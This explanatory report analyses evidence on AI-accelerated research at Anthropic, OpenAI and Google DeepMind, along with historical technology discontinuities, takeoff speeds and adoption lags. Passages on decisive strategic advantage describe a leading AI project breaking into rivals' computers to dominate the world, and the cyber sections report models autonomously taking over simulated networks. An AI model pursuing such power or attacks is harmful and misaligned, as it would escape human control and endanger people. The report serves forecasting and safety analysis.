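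Surveys give similar numbers but weaker evidence. METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, who reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in its speed. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Self-reports can be badly wrong, as in the 2025 trial, where developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. A new randomised trial would be more reliable, but Kwa reports that developers had become too attached to their AI tools for METR to run one.

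### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this using Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

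The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
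| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is lower when other developers' models are included, which METR suggested may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

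METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of that 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident about computing power and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

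Outsiders can check only part of this. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR described what it could not discuss in a table and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. That finding bears directly on whether experiments will run short, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

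### Anthropic's threshold

A twofold speed-up matters to Anthropic's safety policy. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

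METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly 2.

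On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers speed-ups that Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed, and it based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The announcement therefore shows what Anthropic expects, but adds little evidence of how much AI had already sped up its research.

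### An earlier acceleration

AI progress had sped up once before, when AI could do little research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

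In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist uses this episode to offer a rival explanation of METR's result. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once by about the same amount, and Anthropic did so later because it began large-scale reasoning training later. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect the two doublings to have compounded, so that the leading models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not improving that fast.

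This explanation fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and its view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It does not obviously explain why METR, after seeing much more data, attributed most of the current pace to AI. Anthropic probably redacted the evidence that could settle the question.

The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz says that scores from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but that scores from unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the same data fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Part of the measured doubling may therefore come from one unusually good model.

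### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 1/4, its loss would be $\ln 4$, or 1.39. At 1/2, the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so it is 4 in the first example and 2 in the second. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4 equally likely tokens.

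In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that much of what AI can do comes from getting better at prediction, and published the company's record of pretraining loss. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 percent a year and then by 14 percent. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

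Loss had been a poor guide to the progress of OpenAI's models, so the 7.1 does not mean that they began improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ratio is therefore high partly because it divides by a very small number. During those years OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

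Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published the company's loss curve, noting that loss leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores did overall (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). Nobody knows whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

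OpenAI may also have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that the company had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described the model behind the February–March break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If two and a half years of steady research reached the models within six months, loss would fall five times as fast during those months as the research was advancing. OpenAI could then have combined the delayed improvements with computing power it already had. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI for the break should first rule it out.

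There are smaller doubts about the measurement. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make progress before 2026 look too slow and inflate the ratio. The change could not explain the sharp fall in 2026, because it came about two years earlier. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

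Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December suggesting that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If the new models predict text much better but gain less from extra tokens, their loss could fall sharply without test scores improving as much. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. Until someone tests it, the fall in loss is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that its models are improving faster overall or that AI is the cause.

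### The result from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

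Weeks later, the senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true. Research gets harder as the easier ideas run out, so AI might contribute a great deal while the overall pace stays the same. The speed-up might also have come after the period that DeepMind analysed. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, though outsiders cannot check DeepMind's internal index or Anthropic's redacted data.

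Two companies where AI writes most of the code have reported very different effects on their progress. This fits Kwa's caution that coding is only part of a researcher's job, and is a reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as typical of the industry.

### Choosing what to test

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI was speeding up its engineering work more than its research judgement. If that remained true, people choosing which experiments to run could hold back progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement separately by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which the model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It compared the model with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and the efficiency of the best models had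 doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Better choices of this kind would ease the compute bottleneck. If the gain applied to all of a company's research, it would be equivalent under Kwa's rule of thumb to 2.3 times as much computing power, which would make research about 1.45 times as fast even if coding got no faster. But eight tasks are limited evidence that the gain applies so widely. Choosing a good next experiment within a set task is also easier than deciding which problem deserves a year of work, a decision whose results take much longer to appear.

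### Steady growth, super-exponential growth or a singularity

Suppose METR's central estimate is right, and in the year after October 2025 Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace. That figure is consistent with very different futures. The table shows total progress since October 2025, measured in years at the earlier pace, for three curves that all reach 2.0 after one year. It treats equal steps on the index as equal percentage gains in capability, so a constant pace means capability grows exponentially.

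| Type of growth | Progress after $t$ years | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, at twice the earlier rate | $2t$ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Super-exponential, no singularity | $(e^{1.256t} - 1)/1.256$ | 0.70 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Singularity | $2t/(2 - t)$ | 0.67 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Infinite |

After a year, these curves differ only in how progress was spread over the year, and the differences are small. dprkay gives Anthropic's recent pace as 29 index points a year, which makes the earlier pace about 15. At six months, the last two curves are less than half a point apart, and both are about 5 points below the first. By comparison, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its similar index, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A few measurements this uncertain cannot reliably separate any of the three curves, and cannot separate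 the last two at all.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* made this comparison more formally. It fitted eight curves to four measures of AI capability, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date. It fitted each curve to only the earlier data, predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a single observation or a short stretch of data would change which curve did best.

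Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, as one would expect from a new training method. But several curves that keep accelerating fit individual measures about as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

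The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and the measure had only one year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected. The other three measures, which showed acceleration, consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. That acceleration may not carry over to work that is harder to check, including much of AI research.

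Loss is even less suited to detecting a singularity. In practice, its lower limit is above zero because no model can predict every token of a text it hasn't seen. So a rapid fall must eventually slow down, whatever happens to the abilities people care about.

By April 2027, the three curves in the table would be more than 20 index points apart, much more than the error in a single score. Scores from then could rule out these particular curves, but finite data still could not establish a singularity, as Ord points out.

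A longer record would not by itself show whether AI was causing the acceleration. Anthropic's staff, chips and AI systems all grew during the period METR studied, so METR's estimate of the pace does not establish the returns to research, and Tadepalli's range for efficiency returns remains about as wide as before. If a new training method had doubled the pace once, the pace should now level off, whereas if AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, even after allowing for the extra staff and chips. Companies could make this test possible by publishing quarterly figures on how much of the research AI does, how many people and chips it works with, and how fast the models improve.

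## Sudden capability gains and the size of a lead

The second premise of the larger argument is that AI improves faster than people can adapt. It could do this in a jump, making years of progress in one step, or by improving smoothly but very fast. A jump is not necessary for AI to outpace people, nor is it especially disruptive by itself, although arguments about AI often treat it as the dangerous case.

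### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a single step that delivers many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, explains how to calculate its size in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and a longer one as large. It calls a jump robust if the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

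Growth can become very fast without a discontinuity. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the yearly increase in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. But the new records came so close together that no single one was more than ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

Steady improvement can also look like a jump when it carries a technology past a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of Atlantic crossings. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew in 1903 at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts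 that flight 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The airspeed record did not jump more than ten years ahead of its own trend until 1956.

Someone could have predicted the change by following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following crossing times alone. Grace thinks observers could have predicted the arrival of intercontinental missiles in the same way. The first ones cut the Moscow to New York journey from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far, so the first one to cross an ocean was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

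### How common jumps have been

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. The biggest jumps included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser.

Nuclear weapons are a particularly clear case of a sudden capability gain. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice that, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, another 11 doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that gain would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts estimates that it was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress.

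About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained a large, robust discontinuity, but this overstates how common discontinuities are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to have one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies, found 12 with apparently big jumps and guessed that a third of those would survive closer study. That would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, and the article suggests even this may be too high.

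The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years early compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along a curve that headed for infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years early compared with that curve. Its huge lead in size gave its owners very little, as it never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cables.

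AI Impacts checked two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, and found no jump in either that exceeded ten years' worth of progress. Two trends are not much evidence, and ten years is a demanding standard in a fast-moving field. A ten-year jump is a 7 percent improvement for a technology whose performance doubles every century, but a 1,024-fold improvement for one whose performance doubles every year. AI could therefore cause serious disruption through jumps much too small for AI Impacts to count.

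Discontinuities often coincided with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material could conduct electricity without resistance. The increase came 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. At the new rate, ordinary progress would produce an equal increase within ten years.

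### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Writers on AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a "takeoff". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. Institutions would have time to respond to a slow takeoff but practically none to respond to a fast one.

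In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

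In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a commenter who appears to be Christiano later raised that chance to 40 to 50 percent and used a simple model to show where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. In the model, AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces as much as people do, because total output then rises from twice human output to four times. Four years earlier AI produced almost nothing, so with a little growth in human output the economy has already doubled once, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. Total output has then grown by only about half in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast.

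Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can give different results for the same events, because Bostrom measures what AI can do and Christiano measures its effect on the economy, which also depends on diffusion. Suppose AI spreads through the economy for ten years and then goes from human level to far beyond it in nine months. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate and Christiano would call it slow. Now suppose a company spends twenty years secretly taking its AI from human level to far beyond it, then deploys it everywhere at once and doubles world output in a year. Bostrom would call this takeoff slow and Christiano would call it fast.

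Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in 23 years, while doubling in four years requires 19 percent annual growth. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but the slope is very steep. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which also doesn't rely on a discontinuity, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them. Assuming AI gets there by 2100, Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that this would take less than three years and a 10 percent chance that it would take less than three months.

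### The arithmetic of a lead

Speed also determines how much of an advantage a lead gives. If one developer is $L$ months ahead of another, and capability doubles every $D$ months, the leader's capability is $2^{L/D}$ times the follower's. This is the earlier formula for how much capability grows while people adapt, with the lead replacing the time they need to adapt.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
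|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A developer with a six-month lead has 1.4 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. If capability here means software efficiency, the rival could make up for a 1.4-fold gap by using 41 percent more chips, but it could hardly get the 64 times as many chips needed to make up for a 64-fold gap.

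A sudden capability gain by one developer has the same effect as a longer lead. If a company that is two months ahead makes a discovery worth four months of progress, it is six months ahead until others make or copy the discovery.

### Could a lead become decisive?

Bostrom argued that a large enough lead could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world. If a takeoff lasted days, the leading project would probably finish before any rival had started. It might then use its systems to break into rivals' computers, design better weapons or prevent anyone from catching up. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

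The history of nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that a sudden lead is enough to dominate the world. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power equal to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only the United States had them for four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949, and it did not gain control of the world. But it had few bombs at first, and each one took a lot of scarce material, whereas a company with a powerful AI system can make copies as fast as it can find chips to run them. Even so, before its rivals caught up, the company would have to turn its lead into power they could not resist.

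Rivals have several ways to catch up. They could steal a copy of the model, which is a computer file, or train a weaker model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Employees who change companies take ideas with them. Rivals also often find the same improvements through their own research, since they work on similar problems with similar methods.

Whether these routes are fast enough depends on the pace of progress. Suppose it takes three months to collect a leading model's answers and train a new model on them. Even if distillation works perfectly, the copy is three months out of date when it is ready. That leaves the leader 1.2 times ahead with yearly doubling and 8 times ahead with monthly doubling. The leader can also prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the money it could earn by selling access. Theft is quicker, but the thief gets only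 the version that exists at the time and needs enough chips and skilled people to keep improving it.

The objection that rivals can copy the leader is strong when progress is slow but much weaker when it is fast. Fast progress does less to weaken the objection that rivals can do their own research, because a rival whose own AI systems speed up that research can progress as fast as the leader.

### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

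Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic later fitted a straight line to its earlier models' scores on its capability index, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. That is a big step in a field where new models appear every few weeks, but far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

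Other evidence makes the jump look smaller. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was one point above the same line. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index, which covers all developers, had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, against 162.0 on Epoch's trend line. The match is close partly because Epoch used Fable 5's score to fit the line, but there is no sign of a lasting break. Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model than its predecessors, which would raise scores once without changing the pace. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers and not to help from AI, so even a real jump would be weak evidence of recursive self-improvement.

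The jump was clearer in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimates time horizons for security tasks much as METR does for other computer work, but it uses a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-off break or a new, faster pace. It also could not measure precisely how far above the trend they were. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take more than eight hours on every attempt.

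Anthropic held this lead only briefly, as OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 16-day lead amounts to about 8 percent more capability, compared with 44 percent if capability doubled every month.

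### From no successes to no failures

AISI also tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that in the first tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, 38 percent more than the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But no earlier model had ever taken over the whole network, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

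AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight weeks after Sol (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

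Tests of separate skills suggest that the change from never to always reflects a threshold effect rather than an equally large gain in skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that average success rose from 85 percent with Sol to 100 percent with Astra at finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 94 to 100 percent on individual network-attack tasks. These are solid gains, but Sol was already good at both skills.

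Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If an attack has 30 steps and one failure ends it, the chance of completing it is the chance of success at each step raised to the 30th power.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.8% |
| 94% | 16% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

The table illustrates how a model could fail a dozen times in a row and its successor could succeed nearly every time, even if no underlying skill improved abruptly. It is only an illustration because real attackers can retry a failed step and Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy.

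The test was also easier than an attack on a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team may have mattered, because Irregular found that Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, at 52 percent versus 51 percent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

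Threshold effects still make it harder to adapt, because they remove the warning that gradual change would give. A company that judged its security by whether AI could take over a network like its own would have seen nothing to worry about in July and a serious threat in September. Tracking the separate skills would have helped, as tracking the range of aeroplanes would have in 1919, but only for someone who knew roughly where the threshold was. Even AISI, which designed the test, had expected it to last much longer, according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

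### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show directly how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leading companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and estimated a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

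On broader measures the lag is often shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four months and says it resets with each round of new models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

Mozilla also converted the lag into a difference in ability. On METR's tests, the length of tasks that closed models could complete had been doubling every 5.5 months, and open models were 4.4 months behind. The lead formula gives $2^{4.4/5.5}$, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time were one month, the same lag would mean closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

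These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because they compare release dates. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. AISI also cautions that future open-weight models may not match the latest gains as quickly, since GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before Mythos Preview.

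The measurements also don't show how the followers caught up. Distillation, published research and independent discovery could all produce a lag of a few months, but they would not all be affected equally if the leaders stopped releasing their best models. Followers couldn't distill those models without access to their outputs, but they could continue independent research.

### Speed without a jump

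A single jump in AI capability is easier to adapt to than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Suppose someone is starting ten years of training. If AI jumps ahead by five months and then returns to its old pace, they will face 10.4 years' worth of progress by the end, which is close to the ten they planned for. If the pace permanently doubles, they will face 20 years' worth. A single jump would have to deliver ten years of progress at once to disrupt their plan as much.

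The second premise can therefore hold without a sudden jump in capability, as long as progress is fast. Progress in hacking already gives it some support. If a law took two years to draft and pass, the length of security tasks that models can complete would double about five times in that period at AISI's February rate, making it about 34 times as long as when drafting began. This assumes the trend continues, and AISI does not offer it as a forecast. In fields where AI improves more slowly, two years may still be soon enough.

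One developer could in principle gain decisive power without a sudden jump in capability, but only if capability grew much faster than anyone has measured. Competing closed models have been weeks apart, and open-weight models have been months behind, while the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to six months. For a four-month lead to make one developer 64 times as capable as its followers, capability would have to double every 20 days.

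## Whether slow adoption would still set the pace

An AI company could build a system that outperforms every doctor and then wait ten years for hospitals to use it. The third premise of the larger argument rules this out by assuming that new capabilities are adopted without the usual lag. If hospitals, courts and employers adopt AI as slowly as they adopted earlier technologies, people may have time to adjust even when laboratory progress is extremely fast.

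### The case for a long lag

The best-known defence of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limit on speed: invention (new AI methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people's decisions to use the products).

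In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor split the last stage in two. Individuals first learn to use a product, and then firms, professions and laws adapt to it, which often requires many people to act together. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. People who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and adaptation would lead to a world where everyone has highly personalised software.

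Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, one year to become a product, three years for people to learn and ten years for organisations and laws to adapt to, or 16 years in total. If AI made the first two stages ten times as fast, the whole process would still take 13.3 years.

Medicine shows why the later stages are slow. The guide cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. Organisations can be slow to change even where change would improve safety. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise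 it.

### Why electric factories took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor often illustrate the last stage with the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations were running in London and New York by 1881. In 1899, electric light had reached only 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1920.

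A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine, through belts that turned at the same speed. Owners stacked the workshops on several floors around the engine, and certain machines had to stand close to it. According to History News Network, when some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept everything else, productivity barely improved. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the product passed through them. That usually meant a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to pay for one.

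Many offices now use AI much as those first owners used electricity. If a lawyer can draft a contract in one minute but a partner reviews drafts only on Thursdays, the client still gets the contract on Thursday. But offices could reorganise much faster than factories did, because changing who reviews a contract does not require a new building.

### Fast progress, slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than the technology will. They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with those who want existing institutions to stay exactly as they are.

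Kapoor and his co-authors use drug development as their main example. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. Making discovery ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4. If reforms also halved the length of the trials, the total would fall to 4.4 years. They therefore do not treat today's trials as a permanent limit, and want researchers to ask what prevents regulators from accepting more testing by computer simulation.

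Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for this view. The 2025 guide argues that this would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. It concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. The 2026 article treats the possibility as something to measure. In its first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote.

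The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI is normal technology, since they may be gradual only at first. The objection is fair, because the early part of an adoption curve looks gradual whether or not the later part is steep. A better test is how fast adoption is rising.

### How fast AI is spreading

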